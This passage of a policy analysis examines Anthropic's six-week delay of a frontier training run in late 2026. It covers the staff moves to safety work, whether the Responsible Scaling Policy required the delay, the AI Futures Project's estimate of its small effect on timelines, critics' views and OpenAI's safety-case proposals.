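Amodei said of the release pause that the filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's policy may have contributed to the pause if the filters that fell short were the ones the policy requires for known chemical and biological weapons. But the policy sets a fixed minimum for those filters, and Amodei was describing a standard that rises with the model's ability.

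Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the first group of staff came mainly from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models efficiently. They moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The second group, which was larger and which Anthropic was still moving, included several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. These moves may slow Anthropic's model development more than the delay does, because a company can start a postponed run in January, but researchers who have changed jobs are no longer working on the next model's abilities.

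### A new decision or an old promise

Amodei introduced the training delay with the words "We recently decided". He cited no threshold and no requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy in his explanation. He called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral" first steps that he hopes to formalise over time.

The policy's requirement to delay probably did not apply. Amodei wrote in the same passage that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to show. In February, Anthropic had given up its broader commitment to pause.

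The policy may still have influenced the decision indirectly. On 10 November Anthropic had declared that it met its threshold for automated research. The policy's recommendations for the industry at that threshold include security roughly at RAND's level 4 and a strong argument that the models don't have dangerous goals. Anthropic says it uses these recommendations as a "north star" for its own planning. The delay was also aimed at security and alignment, and it came within weeks of the declaration. This is consistent with the policy having shaped Anthropic's priorities, but a company worried about theft and misbehaviour would have chosen those aims anyway.

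Anthropic's requirements for starting training are also unclear. It wants "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This standard doesn't specify which attackers the security has to stop or which alignment tests the current models have to pass. Anthropic could start in January after a large or small improvement and say in either case that it had met its standard. The METR staff working inside the company may be able to judge how large the improvement was.

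The delay fails the first part of the test for constraint because the framework did not require it. It is evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give something up for safety in November 2026, which helps in predicting what they will do next, but it is not evidence that the framework would have made them do so if they had been unwilling.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecast *AI 2027*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

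Lifland (2026) published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* a day after Amodei's essay. It comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, which simulates how AI speeds up AI research. The crucial assumption is that Anthropic delays one pretraining run while the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The group's figures are medians of wide ranges, and they depend on how much research a company can do without a new pretrained model, which outsiders can't observe directly.

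If a six-week delay sets Anthropic back only two to three days, the company makes up about 95 percent of the time. During the delay, its researchers can keep improving their methods and training existing models, and the postponed run benefits from what they learn. The dangerous capabilities may also be several models away, which leaves more time to catch up.

Both claims can be true because they are about different things. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and releases its next model six weeks late. It would lose almost half of its lead in the market, and customers may leave in the meantime, but it could still reach fully automated research almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

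But the low estimate also weakens Amodei's claim somewhat. If research continues and the next model is better when it arrives, the main effect is a later product, and Anthropic falls less than six weeks behind its competitors in the long run. That didn't alarm investors. The shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons.

The estimate also doesn't measure improvements in security and alignment, which Anthropic wanted time to make before it created a more capable model. If the extra staff make the weights much harder to steal by January, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about OpenAI's pause in August. She argued that pacing means companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not that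 they delay for a fixed period.

In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The wait matters more because it repeats with each new frontier model, and because it limits the use of AI to improve AI, which drives most of the acceleration in this kind of forecast. The figures for the longer wait, which Amodei proposes requiring by law, assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. Anthropic's own wait is an experiment, and the company could drop it after one model.

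### Supporters and critics

Lifland considers the measures a step in the right direction but far too small. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and it has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)). It is therefore comparing six weeks with a delay of many years.

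Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about the best kind of rule. Amodei prefers an if-then rule that blocks the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds until their safeguards catch up, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies may spend on AI research. Lifland argues that disputed judgment calls about which models to block are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. A limit on computing power would avoid most of the problems with vague thresholds, since an inspector could measure compliance without deciding how dangerous a model is. But it would restrict careful and careless companies equally.

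*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes the strategy behind the measures. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices, and says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes but not always does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate".

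One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, Anthropic would have given up very little by delaying. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception that blatant. A third thought the staff moves made the announcement more credible, and that Anthropic could reasonably call for everyone to slow down without stopping alone. The public evidence can't rule out the first commenter's suspicion, because Anthropic had published no schedule for the run before it announced the delay.

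A written rule adopted before the next run would make such decisions easier to judge, and OpenAI has said it is working on one. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". This would apply to every such run, whether or not the model had reached Critical. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration for now, and its guidelines as early ones that it expects to change. In September it was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into requirements. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and release.
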